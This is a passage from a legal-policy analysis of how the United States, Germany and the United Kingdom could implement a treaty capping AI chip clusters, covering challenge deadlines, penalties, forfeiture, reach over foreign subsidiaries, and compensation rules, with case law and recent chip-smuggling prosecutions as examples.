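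A firm date in the statute would also give judges a reason not to pause the law. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law, the company asked for a pause so that the Supreme Court could consider the case. The D.C. Circuit refused, partly because Congress and the president had deliberately set a "firm 270-day clock". It treated a temporary injunction as a suspension of the law itself. Judges would have much less reason to refuse a pause if a chip statute required BIS to act only within "a reasonable time" after ratification.

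### Is it fair to owners?

Short deadlines are hardest on people who do not know they have anything to challenge. The university whose physics department had an unreported server would learn that it had a covered cluster months after a 30-day deadline had passed. The Supreme Court thought that making people sue within 60 days or lose their argument would strike many as "grossly unfair". It added that barring defences might violate due process, especially for companies that did not exist when the agency acted.

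Three months after *Yakus*, Congress partly fixed this problem by amending the price-control law. Defendants with a good excuse for not protesting earlier could ask the trial judge for permission to take their objection to the special court. A chip statute could do the same, and it could start the 15-day period for an individual order only when the owner receives the order. These exceptions would slow enforcement against a few owners but would not delay collection from the rest.

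Sending cases to Washington also favours companies that already have lawyers there. Remote hearings would reduce the cost, and local courts could handle disputes about the number or type of chips. Neither change would resolve the more serious objection that one court's mistake would bind the whole country, and no other appeals court would test its reasoning. The Supreme Court could correct the mistake, though perhaps not within 120 days. This is a real drawback and another reason to keep the chips intact until the case ends.

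Criminal defendants should have even more protection. A defendant facing prison should be able to argue that the chip limit is unconstitutional even after every civil deadline has passed, as Justice Rutledge argued in his dissent in Yakus v. United States. This would pose little risk to the government if it already had the servers under seal.

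## Criminal penalties, civil penalties and forfeiture

The penalties in a chip statute must be severe enough that hiding chips is not worth the risk. If they are too severe, a laboratory that finds an overlooked server may not report it. The 1998 Act provides a graduated set of penalties to start from, but the amounts and the rules on mental state suit chemicals better than chips.

### The ladder in the 1998 Act

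| Conduct | Civil maximum in the Act | Adjusted for inflation, 2025 | Criminal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly making, owning or using a chemical weapon | $100,000 per violation | About $192,000, if adjusted like the others | Any term of years; death or life in prison if someone dies |
| Wilfully blocking an inspection | $25,000 a day | $48,119 a day | One year |
| Wilfully failing to keep records or file reports | $5,000 per violation | $9,624 per violation | One year |

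The civil penalties do not depend on how much the owner has at stake. At $2 an hour per chip, the cloud company with 1,024 H100s could earn $49,152 a day before costs, slightly more than the daily penalty for turning inspectors away. The penalty for not reporting the chips at all would be less than five hours' rent. For the Boston biotechnology firm, whose 24 chips would rent for $1,152 a day, the same penalties would be severe. Export law has a better formula, under which BIS can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

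Congress also has to decide who imposes the penalties. Section 501 of the 1998 Act sends inspection and record violations to an administrative law judge in the executive branch, whereas section 229A makes the attorney general sue in a district court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. Failing to report a server is much less like the claims courts traditionally heard than fraud is, so the ruling might not apply to BIS's penalties. It would be safer to let BIS impose small penalties for lateness itself and go to court for large ones.

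### Why "knowingly" is not enough

In criminal law, "knowingly" usually means that defendants knew what they were doing, even if they did not know it was illegal. That works for chemical weapons because their definition already includes a bad purpose, but a chip statute would have no such element. If it punished anyone who "knowingly" possessed a covered cluster, it would apply to every owner who knew they had at least 17 chips, including those who bought them lawfully and had never heard of the treaty.

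The Supreme Court has been uneasy about laws that punish people for failing to register. Los Angeles once required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police after five days in the city. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered, because nothing suggested that she knew of the duty or probably should have known. A chip owner who left a server where it was and did not register it could make the same argument.

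"Willfully" usually requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which can make convictions difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and bought bank cheques for just under $10,000 each to avoid the cash-reporting rule. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four because the jury was not required to find that he knew splitting the payments was a crime. Congress removed the requirement for that offence within the year.

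A chip agency could make wilfulness easier to prove by sending a notice to every buyer in the sales records. An owner who signed for the notice could hardly claim ignorance. An owner also could not escape liability by refusing to count its servers, because courts treat deliberate avoidance of an obvious fact as knowledge.

### Four grades of offence

| Offence | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty |
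|---|---|---|
| Late filing | The owner did not take reasonable care | The chips' rental value for each day late; no prison |
| Concealment, including altered serial numbers | The owner knew of the chips and knew it had to declare them | Twice the chips' value; 5 years; forfeiture |
| Forbidden transfer or relocation | The person knew that the law or an order forbade it | Twice the chips' value; 10 years, or 20 for export; forfeiture |
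| Prohibited training | The person knew that the run was unlawful | Twice the chips' value; 20 years; forfeiture |

These penalties would apply after the amnesty, and the 30-day protection for honest errors would still cover careful owners. If the Boston firm filed ten days late through carelessness, it would owe at most $11,520. Federal law already allows up to five years in prison for possessing a gun with an altered serial number and up to 20 years for export violations.

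The 20-year maximum for prohibited training matches the bill from Sanders and Casar, who compare it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though that crime has carried a minimum of 25 years since 2004. Their "corporate death penalty" would be a poor fit for chips, because dissolving a cloud company would cut off its customers and leave a liquidator trying to sell the hardware.

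### Forfeiture with and without a conviction

Section 229B of the 1998 Act provides for criminal forfeiture, in which a convicted defendant loses property as part of the sentence. It covers the proceeds of the crime and the property used to commit it, but also "any property, real or personal, owned, possessed, or used by a person involved". If a chip statute copied this wording and courts read it literally, a company convicted over one hidden server could lose its headquarters. The statute should limit forfeiture to the chips involved, the equipment used to hide or move them, and the proceeds.

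In a civil forfeiture case, the defendant is the property. The Department of Justice's *Verified Civil Complaint for Forfeiture* (2026), filed in an unrelated case, lists as a defendant "$1,755,148.73 in United States currency". The main advantage for chips is that BIS could proceed when nobody admitted owning them or the owner had fled.

Civil forfeiture can follow an acquittal. A jury acquitted Patrick Mulcahey of dealing in guns without a licence, but in *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984) the Supreme Court let the government seek forfeiture of his guns. The Court reasoned that a civil case requires less proof and that the forfeiture was meant to keep dangerous weapons out of circulation.

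### From seizure to judgment

The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 would govern a chip case unless Congress provided otherwise. Its usual deadlines are:

| Step | Latest day after seizure |
|---|---|
| The government sends notice to anyone who may have an interest | 60 |
| Claimants respond, with at least 35 days from the mailing of the notice | 95 |
| The government files suit or obtains an indictment that covers the property | 185 |

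A claimant must swear to its interest in the property under penalty of perjury, which discourages smugglers from coming forward. If nobody claims property worth up to $500,000, the government can usually take title without going to court. This process could apply to the Boston firm's hidden fourth server, worth about $250,000.

In court, the government must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. If it argues that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must prove a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime.

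The lawsuit would not have to begin until day 185, well past the draft agreement's 120-day deadline, but BIS would hold the chips from the day of the seizure. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women whose cars Alabama police had seized argued that they were entitled to a quick preliminary hearing on whether the police could keep them. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate earlier one. BIS could therefore hold hidden chips while the case went on, though a long delay in filing it might still violate due process.

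The 2000 law gives innocent owners a defence that earlier owners lacked. In *Calero-Toledo*, the yacht case, the company that had leased out the boat lost it despite knowing nothing of the marijuana on board. Now an owner can keep its property by proving that it did not know of the offence, or that it did all it reasonably could to stop the offence after learning of it.

The innocent-owner defence does not apply to forfeitures under customs law, which lets the government seize goods that someone is trying to export illegally. Once the government shows probable cause in a customs case, the owner has to prove that the goods are not forfeitable. Smuggled chips can fall under customs law, so the choice of statute may determine whether an innocent owner has any defence.

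### How much the government may take

In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines covers civil forfeiture if the forfeiture is at least partly a punishment. The government had tried to seize a man's mobile home and body shop after he sold two grams of cocaine.

The closest case to the forfeiture of an undeclared chip is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence, for which the largest fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The majority thought he had done little harm, because the government would have lost only the information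 that the cash had left the country.

BIS would reply that, for chips, the missing information is itself the harm, since a treaty cannot work if members do not know where the clusters are. That is a good argument for forfeiture when an owner deliberately conceals chips, but a bad one when an owner files a form late. The size of the fine also matters, because Bajakajian stood to lose about 71 times the maximum fine. If Congress copied the 1998 Act's $5,000 penalty, the owner of a $250,000 server could argue that forfeiting 50 times the fine was excessive. A penalty of twice the chips' value would show that Congress considered concealment serious.

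*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) is less relevant to a federal case. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from a man who sold a small amount of heroin, an offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the ban on excessive fines applies to the states, but it already applied to the federal government. The decision would matter if states passed their own chip laws.

### Forfeiture as a way to avoid paying

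The government does not have to pay for property it takes through lawful forfeiture. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of a car because her husband had used it with a prostitute, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that she was not entitled to compensation. Congress later gave innocent owners a defence in most federal cases, but the rule on compensation remains.

Forfeiture could tempt a government short of money. If the statute declared every covered cluster forfeit, BIS could take the cloud company's chips without paying the $19.2 million. Courts would probably resist, because the owner broke no law by buying the chips. The raisin growers in *Horne* defeated a fine for refusing to hand over their crop, and a chip owner could argue that Congress had simply relabelled a taking as a forfeiture.

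The result in *Culley* also understates the justices' concerns about civil forfeiture. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether modern practice fits the Constitution, and the three dissenters described how police departments profit from seizures. Forfeited money should therefore go to the Treasury, not to BIS.

A statute that promised payment but cancelled it for anyone who missed a deadline would create a subtler version of the same problem. The Boston firm would lose $750,000 for filing a form late. BIS should pay owners who file late the normal price minus the penalty.

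### AI chips the government has seized

Most of the chips the US government has seized were on their way to China in violation of export law. The best-documented seizure was in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Houston. In May 2025, agents removed pallets from a New Jersey warehouse where workers had been covering Nvidia's labels with stickers for an invented brand, Sandkyan. The smugglers thought a thief had taken the goods and wired $1 million to a government-controlled account to get them back.

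*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS agent, lists 91 boards with eight H200 chips each, 20 boards with eight older A100s each, 31 servers and other parts, worth about $30.3 million. The H200 boards alone held 728 chips, about 45 times the draft agreement's limit.

In December 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reported total seizures of more than $50 million in hardware and cash. The network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. A Houston businessman, Alan Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty. The Wire China reported that two other men pleaded not guilty. It also reported that on the day the department revealed the case, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A chip statute should state that a later change in the limit does not excuse earlier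 violations.

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with using a sham property company to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s reached China. Agents stopped ten supercomputers containing H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

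The cases from 2026 involve more money, but much of the hardware was already gone. In March, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, which is not a defendant. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) puts the value of the hardware forwarded to China at $510 million. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes allegations that the group showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and one is at large.

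In October, agents arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Forfeiture is of little use against chips that left the country two years ago, so the standstill order matters more than the penalty for breaking it.

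### A lender whose borrower hid chips

Suppose the cloud company, which owes $24 million on its 1,024 H100s, declares 900 of them and moves the other 124 to an unmarked warehouse. BIS finds and seizes the 124 chips, which are worth about $2.3 million at $18,750 each.

The lender recorded its claim on the chips before the company hid any, so the 2000 law treats the lender as an owner. If the lender proves that it did not know about the hidden chips, a judge can give the chips to the government and order the government to pay the lender for its interest. The lender could not take the chips itself because 124 H100s would be a covered cluster. If the lender's auditors had noticed the gap in March and the lender had said nothing until June, it would probably lose.

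The 2000 law bars the innocent-owner defence for contraband and other property that is illegal to possess. If the chip statute made undeclared clusters illegal to possess, BIS could argue that even an innocent lender had no defence. The statute should say that this bar does not apply to lenders who lent lawfully. It should also preserve the defence when BIS catches a borrower exporting chips, because the government could otherwise defeat the lender's claim by suing under customs law.

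Forfeiture would barely punish the borrower. The company owes more than all its chips are worth, so the $2.3 million would go to the lender and reduce the company's debt, just as if it had surrendered the chips. A civil penalty of twice the hidden chips' value, about $4.7 million, would hurt more, but an insolvent company might never pay it. The threat of prison for the managers who hid the chips would then be the main deterrent.

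Lenders could also help prevent concealment, because they have their own reasons to count the hardware that secures their loans. Congress could require them to report missing chips within five days and guarantee the claims of lenders that do.

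## Hardware abroad and foreign owners

Article V of the draft agreement makes each government responsible for covered clusters "within their jurisdiction". If an American company owns a data centre in Germany and both countries have joined, Germany must bring it under monitoring. But if the data centre is in a country that has not joined, the agreement does not bind the host government, and the US government can say that the chips are outside its jurisdiction.

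"Jurisdiction" could mean more than territory. Article I requires governments to prevent superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests the two differ, and international law lets countries regulate their own nationals abroad. Scher and colleagues do not say whether a company's foreign hardware counts. Their draft requires governments to presume against transferring chips to non-members, but this doesn't cover chips already there. It also forbids governments to assist prohibited research, including when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A foreign cluster doing ordinary commercial work falls outside both rules, so nobody has to declare it or admit inspectors.

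The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that member governments could secretly move research to unmonitored countries. Companies could do the same, but Article XII lets members seize or destroy hardware anywhere, as a last resort, to stop someone from building superintelligence. An American company might prefer inspections to the risk of losing its hardware.

### How a statute reaches abroad

American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The leading modern case is *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought in Australia. They relied on the main US ban on securities fraud, arguing that some of the deception took place in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them because nothing in the ban showed that Congress meant to cover shares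 traded only on foreign exchanges.

Justice Alito (2016), in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community*, turned this reasoning into a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress clearly applied the provision to conduct abroad. If not, the judge asks whether the conduct relevant to the provision happened in the United States. For a ban on possessing an undeclared cluster, that conduct is possession, so without a clause extending it abroad, the ban would probably not cover a cluster in Dubai even if managers in Seattle made every decision about it.

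A chip statute needs separate language for foreign hardware, because broad wording about commerce is not enough to cover it. In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), an American maker of remote controls had won about $96 million from a former distributor that used its trademarks around the world. U.S. trademark law covers "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", but the Supreme Court held that this wording did not extend the law to infringement abroad.

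It may need that language several times. In *RJR Nabisco*, the European Community and 26 of its member states accused a tobacco company of helping to launder drug money. The Court held that the racketeering law's prohibitions can cover crimes abroad, but that the law's separate right for victims to sue does not cover injuries suffered there. According to Justia's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Cmty* (2016), the Court was concerned about international friction and wanted clear direction from Congress. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, in the Virginia Law Review, objects that four justices rejected several signs of Congress's intent and raised the standard Congress must meet. Even if that objection is right, a drafter has to satisfy the Court's standard. The duties to declare chips and keep them in place, the civil penalties and the forfeiture clause should each state whether they apply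 abroad.

The best short model for the criminal provisions is section 229(c) of the federal criminal code, which Congress added in the 1998 Act. It applies the chemical weapons ban to conduct in the United States, conduct by US nationals abroad, and attacks abroad on US nationals or US government property. The parts about attacks would be of little use in a law on possessing chips.

A chip statute should name permanent residents and companies as well as nationals. A "national" is a citizen or someone else who owes permanent allegiance to the United States, which probably excludes foreigners with permanent residence. The term may also exclude companies, since the 1998 Act elsewhere lists nationals and American businesses separately.

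### Citizens, branches and subsidiaries

Owners who are U.S. citizens are the simplest case. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American living in France who had ignored a subpoena to return and testify. Congress could likewise require an American in Dubai to declare 24 H100s, although BIS could do little to enforce the duty unless the owner returned or had assets in the United States.

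A foreign branch is also fairly simple to handle, because it is part of the same company. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, published in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), define "United States persons" to include an American company's foreign branches. A chip statute could copy that definition.

A foreign subsidiary is a separate company formed under another country's law, and American sanctions treat it in two ways. The Cuba rule is in the eCFR section *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*.

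| | Cuba | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the subsidiary | Directly subject to US jurisdiction | Still a foreign company, but may not knowingly do business that its parent could not |
| Test | "Owned or controlled" by Americans, with no percentage | At least half the equity, a majority of board seats, or other control |
| Penalties | The subsidiary itself is liable | The American parent faces civil penalties |

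The Iran rule suits chips better because its test is clearer and American courts can easily reach the parent company. The *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes Iran as the only programme under the main emergency sanctions law that extends most of its bans to every American-controlled foreign company.

Congress ordered the Iran ban in August 2012. President Obama imposed it by executive order 60 days later, and in December the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued the detailed rule, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012). That speed is encouraging for a treaty with a 120-day limit, though the Treasury was adding to an existing programme.

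The 2012 law let parent companies escape penalties by selling the subsidiary within 180 days. Copying this provision would be dangerous, because a cloud company could sell its subsidiary and leave the cluster running under a foreign owner, out of reach of both the statute and the treaty. A chip statute should forbid such a sale unless the buyer accepts monitoring.

### When the host country objects

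In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, a Detroit trailer maker, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers that a French lorry company planned to export to China. Fruehauf owned two-thirds of the subsidiary. The French directors went to court, warning that cancelling the order would ruin the business and put more than 600 people out of work. The court appointed a temporary administrator, who went ahead with the order, and the Treasury accepted that Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

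A court in a country outside the treaty could do the same with a data centre. The American parent might then lose access to its own logs, and BIS would know less than it did before it issued the order.

The European Union went further and passed a blocking statute in 1996. It forbids EU companies to comply with listed American laws, which now include the Cuba and Iran restrictions, unless the European Commission gives permission. Under the Commission's guidance, an American company's EU subsidiary must obey the blocking statute, but its EU branch need not. A statute modelled on the Iran rule could therefore force a company to choose between an American penalty and a European one.

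*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how hard it can be to avoid that choice. In November 2018, after the United States had restored sanctions on Iran, Telekom cancelled phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian state bank. Telekom belongs to a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applies even if no American official has given a company an order. If the evidence suggests a company cancelled a contract to comply with American sanctions, the company must prove it had another reason. A court may still uphold the cancellation if reversing it would cause disproportionate losses.

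None of this would apply unless the EU added a chip statute to its list, which it would have no reason to do if it had joined the treaty. The danger is greatest in countries that stay out of the treaty and want to keep the data centres.

### Less direct methods

Congress could require American parent companies to use their votes to have their foreign subsidiaries declare chips and admit inspectors. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has a similar rule for accounting controls, under which a company with half or less of the votes in another firm need only use its influence in good faith. The presumption that US statutes don't apply abroad would hardly matter, since the parent would be acting in the United States. But the *Fruehauf* dispute shows that local directors may have duties of their own, and a minority shareholder can be outvoted.

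BIS could also stop Americans from selling parts, software or repairs for undeclared clusters abroad. The Iran rules similarly ban approving, financing or facilitating a foreigner's forbidden deal. The MIRI team expects the stock of useful chips in non-member countries to shrink as hardware breaks and becomes obsolete. Because that could take years, a supply ban is a poor substitute for monitoring, though it is a reasonable penalty for refusing to be monitored.

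Relying on the host government causes the least conflict. If that government has joined the treaty, American officials should let it carry out inspections and give it their sales records. A government that has not joined might still allow monitoring at particular sites. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan, which admits nuclear inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The MIRI team would also offer hesitant countries access to the coalition's computing clusters.

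The statute should combine these methods. Every American parent would declare the chips that its controlled subsidiaries hold anywhere, because it can usually do so from records at headquarters. In non-member countries, the parent would also have to prevent prohibited training and unapproved transfers, and ask the host country to admit inspectors. A company that tried in good faith but could not comply without breaking local law should have a defence. *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) supports such a defence, because the Supreme Court refused to let a Swiss company lose its case for withholding bank records that Swiss law barred it from producing.

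### Foreign owners inside the United States

Foreigners who keep chips in the United States should have the same duties, size limits and deadlines as Americans. Harsher rules for Chinese owners would give China a reason to treat American owners the same way.

Equal treatment also has to include access to compensation. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the U.S. government had requisitioned. But a federal statute generally lets foreigners sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their home country lets Americans sue its government. Congress should waive that requirement for chip owners, because an owner who could not sue for money might get an injunction instead.

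Embassies need a different rule. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars American officials from entering a foreign embassy without permission and from searching or requisitioning the property inside. A foreign government could keep three servers in its embassy, and American officials could not use a warrant to search for or seize them. The draft agreement has no provision for this. Negotiators could require each member to declare the chips in its own embassies or agree not to exceed the limit there.

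A foreign state's commercial hardware should not get immunity. American law generally denies foreign governments immunity from lawsuits over their commercial activities. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from prosecution, though it left open whether other law might. A chip statute should expressly cover state-owned companies and investment funds.

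Foreign owners may have one remedy that Americans lack, because many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration. The Swedish company Vattenfall did this over Germany's nuclear phase-out. The United States has about 40 bilateral investment treaties in force, though none with China. These cases take years and usually end with the investor receiving money or nothing, so they put a chip programme's budget at more risk than its timetable.

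The US government has a good record in such cases. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its product. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2005, reasoning that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose is ordinarily not an expropriation. That reasoning would help defend a limit on training, but it would help much less if BIS had taken an owner's servers, because the dispute would then probably be about how much compensation the owner was due.

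A chip treaty could exclude arbitration claims by foreign investors. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, let governments block arbitration over tobacco controls. An exclusion in a chip treaty would bind only its members, so investors from other countries could still rely on older treaties. Owners might also move their chips into a company in a non-member country. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's cigarette packaging law, but a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse. Excluding arbitration would be fair only if foreign owners could get compensation in American courts.

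### A data centre in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud company has 10,000 H100s in a Gulf state that has not joined the treaty.

| Structure | Company's duties | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Declare the chips, prevent prohibited training and transfers, seek inspections | The host refuses to admit inspectors |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The same, through the parent | A local court replaces the managers |
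| 49 percent stake, with a local partner in control | Report what it knows, vote for monitoring, stop supplying the site if it loses | The partner outvotes it |

A company that owns only 49 percent of a site might still control it if it runs the servers under a management contract. The statute should count that as control, or companies could avoid the stricter duties by selling a few shares.

The company could file its declaration within days. Inspections would be harder, because an American warrant has no force in the Gulf. The host government could also forbid the company to take the chips home, and BIS might then order the company to switch them off remotely. That would stop dangerous training, but it would also cut off local customers and give the host government a reason to seize the building. BIS should therefore need the same evidence of prohibited training that it would need to ban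 the use of chips in the United States.

### A cluster leased to a foreign customer

Now suppose the cloud company leases 64 H100s in Virginia to a drug maker in the same Gulf state. The chips are in the United States, so Article V applies in full and the company must declare them. The treaty is less clear on whether the drug maker may keep using them. Article I allows only members to "own or operate" such chips, but the commentary on Article VI lets non-members rent them remotely under monitoring. Congress could reconcile the two by defining the operator as whoever controls the machines on site.

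If the customer started a prohibited training run from abroad, the computation would still take place in Virginia. A court would probably treat the run as conduct in the United States, but the statute should say so. Prosecutors might never get the customer extradited, but the cloud company could cut off the customer's access immediately.

If the company has instead shipped the 64 chips to the customer, it still owns them and must declare them, but it cannot inspect or move them without the customer's help. BIS should require new leases to let the owner recall the chips if needed to comply with a treaty. For leases already signed, a Gulf court would decide whether the customer had to return the chips early, and it might well rule against the company.

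## Germany and the United Kingdom: different rules on compensation and courts

A company with chips in Virginia, Frankfurt and London would face three implementing statutes under one treaty. The legal systems differ most sharply when a statute orders owners to give up property but does not mention payment. In the United States, the owner would normally have to hand over the chips and sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. In Germany, the statute would be void, and a court would cancel the order. British judges would presume that Parliament meant to pay compensation, but Parliament can expressly rule it out.

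### Germany: no expropriation without a compensation clause

Article 14(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows expropriation only for the public good and only under a statute that itself fixes the nature and extent of compensation. The statute can do this with a formula. The payment must strike a fair balance between the public and the owner, so it can be less than market value.

A dispute over a gravel pit shows how strictly the courts apply this rule. Since 1936 a firm near Rheine, in north-western Germany, had dug sand and gravel from pits that reached into the groundwater. In 1973 the authorities refused it a permit to continue because the pits came within 120 metres of the local waterworks' wells. The firm sued the state of North Rhine-Westphalia for compensation rather than for the permit. The lower courts ruled in its favour, although the water law had no clause on compensation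 for such a refusal.

The Federal Constitutional Court (1981) rejected that approach. An owner who thinks an order amounts to expropriation can claim compensation only if a statute provides for it. If none does, the owner must ask an administrative court to cancel the order. Owners may not let the order stand and claim money instead, and those who miss the deadline for challenging it lose both remedies. (The firm had a further problem, because the court held that owning land does not include a right to use the groundwater beneath it.)

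A German chip statute would therefore fail if it relied on a general right to sue for money, as an American one could. A German administrative court may not apply an expropriation statute that lacks a compensation clause. It has to pause the case and refer the statute to the Federal Constitutional Court, the only court that can declare it void. In the gravel case, the referral took 1,098 days.

German civil courts still award some compensation that no statute provides for, a practice that Lege (2012), in *Art. 14 GG für Fortgeschrittene*, a guide to Article 14 for law students, considers constitutionally questionable. Such compensation would not help much with chips. Winter's *Property and Environmental Protection in Germany* explains that a claim of this kind for the harmful side effects of public projects covers only damage that has already happened. Owners who can still prevent the damage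 must sue to prevent it, and a laboratory that had just been ordered to send its servers away could still bring such a suit.

Leaving the details of payment for later is also risky. A European human rights judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, describes a case from the state of Thuringia, which in 2003 approved a motorway across a quarry company's land. After the company sued, the state added a "clarification" that landowners were entitled to compensation, with the amount to be settled in later proceedings. The company dropped its case, and in 2010 a German appeals court refused to compensate it for the quarrying business. A chip owner's lawyer who knew of this case would not withdraw a lawsuit in return for a vague promise of compensation.

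The statute must also be precise about why the state may take property. In a 2013 case about the Garzweiler coal mine, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament has to specify the purpose, the conditions and the kinds of project. Permission to expropriate for "a project serving the common good" was not enough. A chip statute should therefore name consolidation under the treaty as its purpose and describe the facilities that may receive the hardware. Winter notes that if the chips went to a private cloud company, the state would have to make sure the company served the public interest.

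Germany's parliament can transfer title directly by statute, much as Congress did with plutonium in 1946. Hamburg took title to dikes this way after a 1962 flood killed more than 300 people, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1968. But in the gravel decision, the court said that legislatures may not choose freely between taking property by statute and authorising officials to take it, because owners can challenge an official's order in the ordinary way. A chip statute that transferred title directly would need a convincing reason, such as a treaty deadline too short for individual orders.

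### The reactors that Germany closed but did not take

Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations is the best guide to what counts as expropriation. A 2002 law gave each reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce but set no closing date. In late 2010 parliament enlarged the quotas, which extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates. The new Act was dated 31 July 2011, only 142 days after the disaster.

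The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall argued that Germany had expropriated them. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in its judgment of 6 December 2016. It held that expropriation requires the state or somebody else to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired the reactors. A limit on use counts as regulation even if it makes the property almost worthless. The court reasoned that the state often removes things because they are a burden, such as the proceeds of crime and dangerous breeds of dog, and not because it wants them. It said Parliament needs room to do this without always paying compensation.

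The case law on this definition has not always been uniform, as the 2016 judgment acknowledged. In 2012, Lege complained that the court had adopted the definition without citing its contrary decision of 1991, an omission he called dishonest.

The state may still have to compensate owners for regulation. When regulation removes a specific property interest, parliament must consider especially carefully whether owners can reasonably bear the loss without compensation. The answer depends heavily on how far the owner is responsible for the problem. But compensation is supposed to be the exception, and parliament should first try to reduce the burden with exemptions or transitional periods.

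The 2011 Act failed this test in two ways. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their 2002 quotas within their own groups before the closing dates, and the Act provided no compensation for investments companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the Act and left the closing dates in force in the meantime. The ruling came about five years and four months after the date of the Act, and the case had not reopened any reactors.

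Paying the companies took even longer. Parliament amended the Act in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court found in 2020 that the amendment had never taken effect, partly because the European Commission had not formally approved it. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion.

Swedish state-owned Vattenfall had also taken Germany to international arbitration in 2012. Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016), writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, put the claim at about €4.6 billion. Vattenfall dropped the claim as part of the settlement and received about €1.4 billion. Lavranos (2016), in *The German Constitutional Court Judgment in the Vattenfall case*, observed that opponents of investor arbitration had criticised the arbitration far more than the constitutional case, although both concerned the same decision.

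The reactor owners litigated for almost ten years without delaying the closures, which is fairly reassuring for a chip treaty. But chips, unlike reactors, can be moved abroad during a lawsuit, so Germany would need a standstill order to keep them in place before it could tolerate such slow litigation.

### Transfer, relocation and destruction in Germany

| Order | Likely category | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
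| Transfer title to the state or a cloud company | Expropriation | Always, under a rule in the statute |
| Move the chips; the owner keeps title and uses them remotely | Regulation | Only if the burden would otherwise be disproportionate |
| Move the chips; somebody else uses them | Probably expropriation | Always, under a rule in the statute |
| Destroy the chips | Regulation, if nobody acquires anything | Probably, if the owner bought them lawfully |

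The second and third rows differ because Lege treats a forced transfer of use as expropriation even when the owner keeps title. His example is a cable car whose operator acquires the right to pass over private land. A receiving data centre that rented out a laboratory's idle servers would be in a similar position. The statute should therefore forbid data centres to use chips that belong to others, unless it compensates the owners.

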